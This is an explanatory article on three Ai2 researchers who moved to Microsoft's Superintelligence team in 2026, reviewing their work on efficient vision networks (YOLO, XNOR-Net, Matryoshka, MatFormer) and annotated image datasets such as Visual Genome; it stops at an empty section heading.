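# The research records of Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, and what they say about Microsoft's own AI models

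## The three researchers and the team they joined

Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna are computer scientists at the University of Washington who joined Microsoft in March 2026. They came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. Farhadi, who works on computer vision, had run the institute since July 2023. Hajishirzi works on language models, and Krishna on systems that combine images with text. At Microsoft they joined the Superintelligence team, which is part of the Microsoft AI division and builds the company's own large models. The models' names start with MAI, as in MAI-Image, which creates pictures, and MAI-Code-Flash, which writes code.

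Ai2 published far more about how it built its models than most leading laboratories do, so the three left an unusually full record of how they work. Whether we can predict Microsoft's next models from that record depends first on facts about the move, such as who else went and what Microsoft wanted them for, and on how much of the published work was theirs.

Ai2's staff of about 200 learned on Thursday 12 March that Farhadi was stepping down as chief executive and that the next day would be his last, according to the Seattle news site GeekWire. Bill Hilf, who chairs the institute's board, said he and Farhadi had discussed the change for about six months. Hajishirzi and Krishna still spoke for Ai2 at Nvidia's GTC conference the following week. The week after that, GeekWire reported that both were going to Microsoft with Farhadi to work under Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI,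 and that all three would keep their university posts.

### Three careers

Farhadi finished his doctorate at the University of Illinois in 2011 under the vision researcher David Forsyth, according to Illinois CS's *Ali Farhadi*. He was a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute when UW CSE (2012) announced his appointment at Washington and introduced him as a specialist in object recognition. He first joined Ai2 in 2015 to lead its computer vision research, according to MIT Technology Review's *Ali Farhadi*. He also co-founded Xnor.ai, which ran neural networks on cameras and other small devices, and which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. He then led machine learning work at Apple until he returned to Ai2 as chief executive. He is known largely for vision systems that run fast on modest hardware.

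Hajishirzi grew up in Iran, studied computer engineering at Sharif University of Technology and moved to the United States at 20 for a doctorate at Illinois. She has taught at Washington since 2014, has worked at Ai2 since 2018 and is married to Farhadi, according to a GeekWire profile. On her university page, *Hannaneh Hajishirzi*, she gives her research aims as a science of language modelling, better post-training (the stage that teaches a model how to behave), and models that look things up in documents. Researchers know her best as a leader of OLMo, Ai2's family of openly documented language models, and of Tülu, its post-training project.

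Krishna has two bachelor's degrees from Cornell, and a master's and a doctorate in computer science from Stanford. An older Ai2 staff page places his research between computer vision and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines. By the time of Ai2's (2026) March newsletter, he was director of PRIOR, the vision group Farhadi had once led. He is known for annotated image collections and Molmo, a family of models that answer questions about pictures.

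### The colleagues who followed

Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer, moved at the same time. She had worked with Farhadi at Xnor.ai and Apple. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft. The six newly reported were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski, and GeekWire said the departures included the core of the OLMo effort. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the group had joined the Superintelligence team and was working on its core mission and post-training.

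This makes the research record a better guide than if the three professors had left alone, since people who had already trained models together could keep doing so. But some of the people behind the post-training work did not go to Microsoft, where their former colleagues now do post-training. Noah Smith, who managed the OLMo and Tülu team with Hajishirzi, stayed at Ai2. Nathan Lambert, who by his own account brought together the team for Tülu 3, left Ai2 in 2026 intending to keep working in the open, as he explained in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*.

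### Why Microsoft wanted its own models

Until late 2025, a contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, kept Microsoft out of this kind of work. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that the contract barred Microsoft from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. It also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train by limiting the computing power used to train them.

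The two companies replaced those terms with an agreement, announced by OpenAI (2025) on 28 October, that lets Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Suleyman announced the Superintelligence team on 6 November. Its chief scientist was Karén Simonyan, who had come to Microsoft with Suleyman in 2024 from their startup, Inflection.

The October agreement kept one limit, a compute threshold that applies if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before someone declares that AGI has arrived. OpenAI put that threshold well above what the leading models of the time had needed. It doesn't apply to models that Microsoft trains without OpenAI's property, which seems to give the company a contractual reason to start from scratch, as well as a commercial one.

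In the meantime, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products under a licence that runs through 2032. An amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April made that licence non-exclusive. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft AI had been working towards self-sufficiency for about a year and would need several more years to reach it.

It is not quite clear who runs the team. Early reports named Suleyman as its leader, but in August 2026 GeekWire called Farhadi its head and gave his title as corporate vice president of AI. Both can be true if Farhadi runs the team day to day and reports to Suleyman. Farhadi's role matters because a head can choose projects that a senior researcher would mostly have to argue for.

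In early September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a lab of about 50 people in its research division, into Microsoft AI. John Langford, who had helped to found the lab, left. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) described the philosophy of the leaders who came from Inflection as scaling and "aggressively not research", with most of the effort going into getting, making and refining data. Langford had lost out in the reorganisation and was critical of it, and the post does not discuss the group from Ai2. But if the description is even partly right, the three researchers' work on training data is more likely to carry over to Microsoft AI than their new network designs.

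### Why the researchers left Ai2

Hilf attributed Farhadi's departure to the cost of the work. Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to ask whether trying to keep up was a good use of charitable money.

Ai2's biggest recent award illustrates the gap. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million to a five-year project for open scientific models, an average of about $30 million a year. The grant stayed at Ai2 when the researchers left. Hajishirzi was a co-principal investigator, but Ai2 (2025) named Smith as the project's leader.

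In March, unnamed people told GeekWire that Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing the institute's overall annual funding with money for particular proposals. They expected the fund, a $3.1 billion foundation created on instructions Allen left, to favour practical applications over building general-purpose open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's work and mission remained the same and that the fund was still developing its own strategies. The fund's *Focus Areas* page describes AI as a tool for improving the health of the planet and its people, which is consistent with the anonymous account but does not confirm it. Ai2 still had full funding for all its 2026 programmes.

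Later events fit a turn towards applied work, though Ai2 has kept building open models. In November, Bishop (2026) reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google would pay the institute about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change. On 1 December the institute released a fully open research agent, which has 4 billion parameters according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. That is small by current standards and far below the scale Farhadi wanted to work at.

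### Training a model, step by step

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It processes and predicts text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. For example, "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful".

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the text. Given "Paris is the capital of", the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, and the training program adjusts the weights to make "France" likelier. Over a text of T tokens the program tries to minimise

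L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss L would be zero only if the model were always certain and always right. Mid-training is a shorter run on selected data, for instance with a larger helping of mathematics. Post-training then teaches the model how to behave and reason. A model fresh from pre-training may meet a question with five more questions, because exam papers look like that, and post-training gets it to answer.

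Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a post-training method in which a program checks the model's answer and sets the reward. If the question is 17 × 23, the program gives 1 if the answer is 391 and 0 otherwise. Lambert recalls that the Tülu 3 paper introduced the method's name.

By a common rule of thumb, pre-training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 released in March 2026, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 6 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Under a limit on computing power, like the one in Microsoft's old contract, a bigger model must be trained on less text, so the limit in effect restricts model size.

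A mixture of experts weakens that link. It is a network with many parallel sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion for any one token. Those 10 billion are its active parameters, and they are the N in the formula. Training the model then takes about as much compute per token as training an ordinary model a tenth of its size, although the computer still has to hold all 100 billion parameters in memory.

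Developers also have to choose the model's training data. The data mixture is the share that comes from each source, say 70% web pages, 20% code and 10% mathematics. Some of the text may be synthetic data, which is generated by a model. For example, a developer might have a model turn an encyclopedia article into questions and answers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, such as training a small model on a large model's worked solutions to algebra problems. In self-distillation, the outputs come from an earlier version of the same model. The difference matters for judging a company's independence, since a model distilled from a competitor's system gets part of its skill from that system.

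To find out whether a choice helped, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system and measures the effect. They might train the same small model twice, with and without code in the training data, and compare the scores in mathematics. Olmo Hybrid has both a different network design and an improved data mixture compared with its predecessor, Olmo 3, so comparing the two finished models would not separate the effects of the two changes. Ai2 relied on controlled pre-training studies for its claim that the new design reached the same accuracy on a standard knowledge test with 49% fewer tokens.

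A vision-language model takes images or video along with text and answers in text. For example, given a photograph of a street and asked how many bicycles are in it, the model might reply "three". A model of either kind is fully open if its makers release the training data, code and evaluation tools as well as the weights. An outsider can run the model with the weights alone, and can search the training data to check whether it included a particular test question.

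### Reading an author list

Papers in this field usually list first the person who did most of the hands-on work, often a doctoral student, and last the senior researcher who supervised it. The last position doesn't show whether that researcher had the idea, rewrote the draft, or mainly found the money for the computers. Papers on large models don't follow this convention. They may list fifty names, either alphabetically or with a core group ahead of everyone else.

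The three researchers are credited with too many papers to have done all the work themselves. The bibliography site CSAuthors lists at least 253 papers for Hajishirzi from 2007 to 2025, or about 13 a year (*Hannaneh Hajishirzi*). It lists at least 218 for Farhadi since 2003 (*Ali Farhadi*) and at least 162 for Krishna since 2015 (*Ranjay Krishna*). Adding these totals would count some papers more than once. For example, FlexOlmo, a language-model paper from July 2025, is on both Farhadi's and Hajishirzi's lists. Farhadi was running a 200-person institute when it came out.

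In a farewell post, Lambert is frank about how loosely credit follows labour. Lambert "squeaked onto" the first OLMo papers by being helpful and doing some basic post-training, but sent 40% more Slack messages than anyone else at Ai2 while getting Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 through post-training. An author list would not show that difference. Smith told GeekWire that Hajishirzi's part in Tülu 3 included keeping the team focused on beating one rival model, which Smith would call only "X". A senior author's record is good evidence of that kind of influence over what a group attempts.

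Hajishirzi's long run of post-training papers as last author suggests that her group cared about post-training for years and that she would back it again. The papers are little evidence of whether she could run a large training job herself. There is better evidence that Microsoft gained that know-how, because Groeneveld, Soldaini and others from the core of OLMo also joined.

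## New network designs tested against a baseline

Four of Farhadi's best-known papers each propose a neural network that needs fewer computing resources and compare it with a baseline, the standard design of the day. YOLO finds objects in photographs, XNOR-Net cuts a network's weights to one bit each, and Matryoshka representations and MatFormer both put usable small models inside a large one. These designs save resources mostly when the finished model runs, not during training. Microsoft has reason to care because it pays for computing every time a customer uses a model.

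Farhadi is the last author on YOLO, XNOR-Net and Matryoshka representations, and Hajishirzi joined him on MatFormer. None of the four first authors is among the former Ai2 colleagues whom press reports have named at Microsoft, so the papers are better evidence of the research Farhadi likes to support than of the skills Microsoft has hired. Even the latest paper, from 2023, is old for this field, and the scores they report are out of date.

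### Finding objects in one pass

Object detection means drawing a box around each object in an image and naming it. In 2015 the leading detectors worked in stages. R-CNN, for instance, used one program to propose about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, a neural network to extract features from them, a classifier to score them, and further steps to adjust the boxes and remove duplicates. Engineers had to tune each stage separately, and the process took more than 40 seconds per image.

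*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) replaced the stages with a single network, YOLO, that turns the whole image into boxes and labels in one pass. YOLO divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid, and the cell that contains the centre of an object has to detect that object. For each cell, the network outputs two candidate boxes, each described by five numbers: two for the position of its centre, two for its width and height, and one for confidence. The network also gives each cell a probability for each of the 20 kinds of object, such as bird, bus and bottle, in the test collection, PASCAL VOC. That makes 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 numbers per cell, and 7 × 7 × 30 = 1,470 for the image.

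A box's confidence should equal the probability that it holds an object times its overlap with the true box. The overlap is measured as intersection over union (IOU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The box's score for a label is its confidence times the cell's probability for that label. For example, a box with confidence 0.8 in a cell with a 0.9 probability for "dog" scores 0.72 for that label.

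Most cells in most photographs contain no objects, and during training their errors would have outweighed the errors from cells that do. Redmon and colleagues therefore multiplied errors in box position by 5 and confidence errors in empty boxes by 0.5.

The usual measure of accuracy is mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it raises more false alarms, averaged over the kinds of object. The table gives results on the 2007 version of PASCAL VOC. DPM is an older method that slides a window across the image, and VGG-16 is a large image network that several detectors used as their core.

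| Detector | mAP | Images per second | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPM, 100 Hz version | 16.0 | 100 | VOC 2007 |
| DPM, 30 Hz version | 26.1 | 30 | VOC 2007 |
| Fast YOLO | 52.7 | 155 | VOC 2007 and 2012 |
| YOLO | 63.4 | 45 | VOC 2007 and 2012 |
| YOLO with VGG-16 | 66.4 | 21 | VOC 2007 and 2012 |
| Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 | 73.2 | 7 | VOC 2007 and 2012 |
| Fast R-CNN | 70.0 | 0.5 | VOC 2007 and 2012 |

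YOLO was more than twice as accurate as the earlier detectors that ran in real time. Those detectors were DPM systems trained on less data, which may explain some of the gap. The two VGG-16 rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same core network and training data. There, YOLO's design made it three times as fast but about 7 points less accurate.

Most of YOLO's errors were badly placed boxes around the right kind of object. Fast R-CNN placed its boxes better, but was almost three times as likely as YOLO to report an object where there was only background. Since the two made different mistakes, combining them raised the best Fast R-CNN score from 71.8 to 75.0, whereas adding a second version of Fast R-CNN raised it by at most 0.6.

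The grid also limits what YOLO can find. Each cell outputs only two boxes, which must share one class, so YOLO has trouble detecting the birds in a flock of small birds. On the 2012 version of the test, it scored 22.7 for bottles, against 49.8 for Faster R-CNN. The gap was only 7 points for cats, which tend to fill more of the picture. YOLO was better than R-CNN on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Its average precision at finding people in Picasso's paintings was 53.3, against 10.4 for R-CNN, although R-CNN had been only five points behind on photographs. Redmon's group blamed R-CNN's region proposals, which earlier researchers had tuned for photographs.

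Other groups have continued to develop YOLO. Ultralytics, a company that makes detectors, released YOLO26 in January 2026, according to *YOLO26* (2026). Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, reported scores from 40.9 to 57.5 for its five sizes, at 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image. These scores come from COCO, a newer test that averages results over IOU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The older test required only 0.5, so the drop from YOLO's earlier 63.4 to 57.5 doesn't mean that detectors got worse.

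In earlier YOLO versions, an object less than 8 pixels across could fall between the points that the training program used to match objects with predictions, and then the network learned nothing from it. Jocher and colleagues treated such objects as 16 pixels wide during matching, which raised the score for small objects from 29.0 to 29.6 in a test on an earlier model. They also took part of their optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights, from work on large language models. Training with it gave a score of 47.4 after 500 passes through the data, compared with 47.0 after 600 passes with the usual optimiser.

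Some of YOLO's main rivals now use the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) reached 60.1 on COCO at 17.2 milliseconds per image and believed theirs was the first real-time detector above 60. They also complained that the speeds reported in papers on YOLO models often exclude the time spent removing duplicate detections. YOLO26 has a mode that doesn't need this step, but it scores 0.6 to 0.8 points lower in that mode.

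Microsoft AI also has a training framework with the name YOLO, but a shared name isn't evidence of shared code.

### Weights of one bit

AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has 61 million weights that take up 249 megabytes, about 32 bits each. Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, wanted networks like it to run on phones. They kept only the sign of each weight, plus one ordinary number per filter to set the scale. (A filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across the image.)

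Write W for the filter's n weights, B for a list of n signs, each +1 or −1, and α for the scale. The aim is to make αB as close to W as possible, which means minimising

‖W − αB‖² = α²n − 2α WᵀB + WᵀW.

The last term doesn't depend on α or B. Whatever positive value α has, the middle term lowers the error most when each sign in B matches the sign of the weight, because WᵀB is then the sum of the absolute weights. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

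α = (|W₁| + … + |Wₙ|) / n,

so the best scale is the mean absolute weight.

For weights of 0.6, −0.4, 0.5 and −0.5 and inputs of 2, −1, 0.5 and 0.5, the ordinary dot product is 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.6. The mean absolute weight is 0.5, so the one-bit version is 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 1.5. The one-bit version needs only additions and subtractions before a single multiplication.

The full XNOR-Net reduces the inputs to signs as well. The inputs' mean absolute value here is 1. The signs of the weights and inputs agree in three places and differ in one, so the result is 0.5 × 1 × (3 − 1) = 1.0. This is a much rougher estimate of the true value, 1.6, but it takes very little computation. XNOR is the logical operation that returns 1 when two bits agree, and a processor of the time could do 64 of these comparisons in one step.

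One-bit weights take up 32 times less memory than 32-bit weights. Rastegari and colleagues also reported a 58-fold speed-up when the inputs were binary too, but they measured it on one typical layer and excluded the time spent fetching data from memory. They derived a theoretical speed-up of 64k / (k + 64), where k is the number of weights in a filter. This is 62 for a typical filter in the networks they studied, which had 2,304 weights, but less than 3 for a filter with only three weights. They therefore left the first and last layers at full precision, so a whole network would gain less than 58-fold.

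The accuracy figures are the percentage of images for which the network's top-ranked label was correct. They come from the ImageNet test, which covers 1,000 kinds of object.

| Network | Full precision | One-bit weights | One-bit weights and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 | 56.8 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.3 | 60.8 | 51.2 |
| GoogLeNet variant | 71.3 | 65.5 | not reported |

One-bit weights did not reduce accuracy on AlexNet. An earlier one-bit method, BinaryConnect, reached only 35.4% accuracy there, and much of the difference seems to come from the scale, α. When Rastegari's group let the network learn α instead of computing it from the formula, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 46.2%. The AlexNet result did not hold on ResNet-18, a deeper and more accurate network, where one-bit weights lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and one-bit inputs lowered it by another 9.6.

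The method also did little to reduce the computing resources needed for training. A single training step usually changes a weight too little to flip its sign, so the training program had to keep a full-precision copy of every weight and add up the small changes there. That copy could be discarded only after training.

### From Xnor.ai to BitNet

Farhadi and Rastegari founded Xnor.ai as a spin-out from Ai2. In *Apple Reportedly Acquires Xnor*, Ward-Foxton (2020) writes that the company had raised $14.6 million, so Apple's reported price of about $200 million was about 14 times that amount. Ward-Foxton also credits both founders with YOLO, though Rastegari is not one of YOLO's authors. In GeekWire's *Apple acquires Xnor.ai, spin-out from Paul Allen’s AI2, price near $200M* (2020), Farhadi said the company had managed to "scale AI out of the cloud to every device out there".

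Reisinger (2020) reported in *Apple buys artificial intelligence startup Xnor.ai* that Apple did not give a reason for the purchase. Bloomberg News' *Apple acquires artificial intelligence company Xnor.ai* (2020) connected it with Apple's push to process data on its own devices, for privacy and speed. Apple clearly valued the people or the software, but the sale doesn't show whether it ever shipped a one-bit network.

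Microsoft Research was working on low-bit models well before the three researchers arrived. *BitNet* (2023) brought one-bit weights to the Transformer and cites XNOR-Net. The next version, described in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), allows each weight to be −1, 0 or +1, which carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. The inputs to each layer keep 8 bits. Reducing the weights more than the inputs roughly fits what XNOR-Net had shown about where accuracy is lost. At 3 billion parameters, the model used 3.55 times less memory than an ordinary model patterned on Meta's LLaMA and ran 2.71 times faster. These gains are much smaller than XNOR-Net's factors of 32 and 58, but they are for a whole language model rather than a single layer.

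The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) states that a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens of text, performed about as well as the leading full-precision open models of its size. Training still required a more precise master copy of the weights, as it had for XNOR-Net.

The citation shows that the BitNet researchers knew of Farhadi's paper, but not that it shaped their design. BitNet also came from Microsoft's research division, whereas Microsoft AI chose the number formats for MAI-Thinking-1.

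### Small models inside a large one

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces for an image or a text, so that similar items get similar lists. A search engine can store an embedding for every item and look for the ones closest to the query's embedding. Longer lists are usually more accurate, but they take more storage and more time to compare. An engineer who wanted embeddings of several lengths had to train several networks, or compress the long lists afterwards and lose accuracy.

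Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, trained one network whose embeddings an engineer can simply cut short. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. Of the 2,048 numbers in an embedding, the first 8 work as an embedding of their own, and so do the first 16, the first 32 and so on. The training program minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₘ cₘ · L(W⁽ᵐ⁾ zᵢ[1:m], yᵢ), for m = 8, 16, 32, …, 2048.

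Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, zᵢ[1:m] is its first m numbers, and yᵢ is the correct label. W⁽ᵐ⁾ is a simple classifier that uses only those m numbers, L is the usual loss for a wrong or unsure answer, and N is the number of images. The factors cₘ, which set how much each length matters, were all 1. The first 8 numbers affect all nine terms of the inner sum, while the last 1,024 affect only one, so training pushes the most useful information into the earliest numbers.

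On ImageNet, the nested embedding was at least as accurate at every length as a network that Kusupati and colleagues had trained for that length alone. They then built a classifier that starts with 8 numbers and uses more only when its confidence is low. It got 76.3% of images right with about 37 numbers on average across easy and hard images, while an ordinary network needed 512 for the same accuracy. The paper's claim of 14-fold smaller embeddings comes from this comparison. An ordinary 2,048-number embedding was still 0.8 points more accurate than the classifier.

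An image search used the first 16 numbers of each embedding to pick 200 candidates and all 2,048 to rank them. It was as accurate as a search that used the full embeddings throughout. In theory it needed 128 times fewer operations, and in practice it ran about 14 times faster.

*MIPIC* (2026) proposes a successor to Matryoshka training but still uses it as a baseline. On one test of sentence similarity, with 16-number embeddings from the text model BGE-M3, MIPIC scored 63.87 and Matryoshka training scored 62.95. With another text model, Qwen, MIPIC led by 3.5 points at 16 numbers and was slightly behind at 1,024. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have also borrowed the idea. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to a dictionary of features that a model seems to use, so that the first part of the dictionary has to work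 without the rest.

*MatFormer* (Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) moved the nesting from the network's output into its weights. Feed-forward blocks account for about 60% of a large Transformer's size and computation, and each block contains a wide layer of artificial neurons. In a MatFormer, the smallest model uses the first eighth of the neurons in each block, and larger ones use the first quarter, the first half or all of them. At each training step the program picks one of the four sizes at random and minimises L(Mᵢ(x), y), the ordinary loss for the model Mᵢ of that size. The largest model contains all the others, so they take no extra space.

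Once the model is trained, an engineer can also choose a different size for each layer. Four sizes and ten layers give 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, although training covers only the four in which every layer is the same size. The best combinations changed size little from layer to layer and grew wider with depth. An engineer can cut a small model out of a MatFormer and put it on a phone, whereas a mixture of experts such as Ai2's OLMoE has to stay in memory whole.

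The main language model in *MatFormer* (2023) had 850 million parameters. All four trained sizes had a lower loss than ordinary models of the same size trained separately. A mixed model using 55% of the full model's compute lost about 1% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 2% for the uniform size an engineer would otherwise have used. However, each size had its own token budget, so the saving seems to come from the extra in-between models rather than the four trained ones.

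The gains were smaller in speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them. With separately trained models, this technique generated text 8 to 10% faster than the large model alone. With nested models, whose outputs match more often and which can share some stored results, it was 14 to 16% faster.

Google has since used the MatFormer design in Gemma 3n, an open model family with two sizes, E2B and E4B. The smaller model is part of the larger one, as bhavinjawade explains in *Understanding MatFormer*. Google DeepMind was one of the institutions behind the MatFormer paper, so this is not independent adoption, but it still shows that Google thought the method good enough to release.

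### Larger models and harder tests

A comparison with a baseline can show that a design is better at the size and on the data tested, but Microsoft would want to know whether the advantage survives in a model hundreds of times more expensive. Of the four papers, MatFormer examines this most directly. Devvrit and colleagues trained models from 78 million to 850 million parameters and fitted the loss with the formula a(ND)ᵇ + c, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They found a = 14.08, b = −0.10 and c = 0.89 for ordinary models, and a = 21.60, b = −0.13 and c = 1.33 for MatFormers. They called the two sets extremely similar and took their results as a sign that the design would carry over to very large models.

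That reading seems too generous. The first term shrinks towards zero as models and datasets grow, which leaves only c. Taken literally, the fits therefore predict that very large MatFormers would have a higher loss than ordinary models, 1.33 against 0.89. An elevenfold range of sizes is too narrow to locate where a curve levels off, so the fits are weak evidence for this prediction and can't support the optimistic reading either.

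Matryoshka search's speed-up dropped from 14-fold to 6-fold on a harder task. With 4.2 million images in 4,202 classes, instead of 1.3 million in 1,000, it needed the first 64 numbers of each embedding to pick candidates. Kusupati and colleagues also trained nested networks on much bigger web collections, but there they could train only one ordinary network for comparison, at full length. For the shorter lengths, they compared the nested embeddings with randomly chosen numbers from that network's embeddings, a far easier baseline to beat than ordinary networks trained at those lengths.

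Even the gain from using a larger model can depend on the test. Robinson and colleagues tested detectors on RF100-VL, a set of 100 varied image collections. Moving from the smallest YOLO11 to the medium one added 11 points on COCO but only 1.5 on RF100-VL, and they concluded that the makers of recent detectors had tuned them too closely to COCO. Their own detector gained 3.9 points on RF100-VL from a similar step in size, so the test left room for improvement. Most of the group work for Roboflow, which makes a competing detector. YOLO26 came out too late for them to include.

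By the usual estimate (6 × parameters × training tokens), training the largest MatFormer language model took at most about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per size. The 2025 BitNet model took about 5 × 10²², and Olmo Hybrid took 2.5 × 10²³, some 600 times as much as MatFormer. To find out whether one of these designs helps in a large model, a team has to train an ordinary model of about the same size for comparison and pay for both. That cost would have been hard to justify at a nonprofit but could be easier to justify at Microsoft. Until someone runs such a comparison, the papers give good reason to expect Farhadi to try efficient designs in small experiments, but only weak reason to expect any of these four in a released MAI model.

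## Annotated image collections and tests of visual understanding

Farhadi's detectors and classifiers learned from photographs that other researchers had collected and labelled, while Krishna produced such material himself. At Stanford in 2016 and 2017, he was first or joint first author on three collections of images or videos that people had described. At Washington and Ai2, he was a senior author on SugarCrepe and BLINK, two tests that exposed gaps in models' understanding of pictures. Given how the field orders its author lists, the Stanford work suggests that Krishna can run a large labelling project himself, while the tests are better evidence of what he asks a group to work on.

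### From sentences to scene graphs

A caption usually describes the main thing in a picture and omits the rest. In *Visual Genome*, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) set out to record nearly everything in a picture, including how the objects relate to one another. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. When asked to list relationships directly, workers tended to give easy ones, such as a man wearing a shirt, so the team asked for plain descriptions first.

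Each worker drew boxes around three parts of an image and wrote a phrase for each. The next worker saw the most similar phrases already written and had to add new ones. Software rejected a phrase if its wording was too close to an earlier one for that image, or to one of the 100 most common phrases in the collection, such as "sky is blue". Workers continued until the image had 50 phrases. Other workers then drew a tight box around every object in each phrase and listed the object's attributes and relationships.

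One of the paper's examples is a street scene with these three descriptions:

| Description | Objects | Attributes | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| man jumping over fire hydrant | man, fire hydrant | none | jumping over (man, fire hydrant) |
| yellow fire hydrant | fire hydrant | yellow (fire hydrant) | none |
| woman in shorts is standing behind the man | woman, shorts, man | standing (woman) | in (woman, shorts); behind (woman, man) |

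Each row is a small graph, with objects as points and relationships as arrows between them. When boxes from two rows overlapped almost completely, a worker confirmed that they held the same object, and a program merged them. Here the man and the hydrant each appear twice, so six mentions become four objects, with two attributes and three relationships. The merged graph, called the image's scene graph, records that the man is jumping over a yellow fire hydrant, which none of the three descriptions includes.

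Visual Genome covers 108,249 images, with an average of about 42 descriptions, 21 objects and 18 relationships per image. It also has 1.77 million question-answer pairs. More than 33,000 people worked on it over six months, after 15 months of experiments with the format.

Three workers voted on each annotation other than objects, and it stayed in only if at least two judged it correct. Workers checked the objects with a faster method. A program also linked each word to its meaning in WordNet, a dictionary database, so that a search for "person" would also find "man". The program chose the right meaning for only 77.6% of a sample of 200 relationships, and workers also reviewed its choices.

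Although voting can remove false statements, it can't correct a skewed choice of photographs. The most common subjects in Visual Genome are skiing, baseball and racket sports, because the images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The most common relationship is "on".

### Relationships and events

Scene graphs made by people can be used to check the output of a program that tries to make them. *Visual Relationship Detection with Language Priors* (Lu, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) introduced a smaller collection for this purpose, with 5,000 images, 100 kinds of object and 70 predicates, the words that link two objects, such as "riding" or "under". That allows 100 × 70 × 100 = 700,000 possible relationships, of which only 6,672 occur in the images. Visual Phrases, a method Farhadi co-developed in 2011, needed training examples of every combination it was to recognise.

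Lu and colleagues instead learned the objects and predicates separately and gave each possible relationship the score

Pᵢ(O₁) · vₖ(O₁, O₂) · Pⱼ(O₂) · f(i, k, j).

Pᵢ(O₁) is the probability that box O₁ contains object i, and Pⱼ(O₂) is the probability that box O₂ contains object j. The term vₖ measures how well the area around both boxes fits predicate k. The last factor, f, depends only on the words and is trained to treat similar relationships alike. For example, pictures of people riding horses help the program recognise someone riding an elephant, because "horse" and "elephant" have similar meanings.

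When given the objects' boxes and names, the program found 47.9% of the labelled predicates, compared with 1.9% for Visual Phrases. People found 98.1% in a similar test. The program found only 8.5% for relationships that never occurred in the training images. *Scene Graph Generation* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a system of this design as the first for detecting visual relationships.

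A version that used only the words found 18.2% of the predicates, while a version that used only the picture found 7.1%. With the objects already identified, guessing the usual predicate worked better than analyzing the picture. Later tests of visual understanding had the same weakness.

*Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2017) extended this kind of labelling to video. In dense captioning, a program has to find each event in a video, mark when it starts and ends, and describe it in a sentence. Events can overlap, as when a man plays the piano throughout a clip and an audience applauds for a few seconds. The ActivityNet Captions collection has 20,000 videos, totalling 849 hours, and 100,000 timed sentences. As with Visual Genome, workers wrote the text first, here a paragraph about the whole video, and then marked the times for each sentence. For about 10,000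 of the videos, a second worker did the same task independently, and the two workers' time spans overlapped by 70.2% on average.

The accompanying model described each event with help from the events before and after it. When the model was given the correct times, this raised its score on METEOR, which compares a caption's wording with that of a human-written one, from 7.85 to 9.46 out of 100. When it had to find the events itself, it scored 4.82. Two years later, in *Activitynet 2019 Task 3*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) reported a score of 9.91 in a public competition on the task. Three of them worked at Microsoft Research Asia, so people at Microsoft were using Krishna's data long before he joined the company.

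### Passing a test without looking

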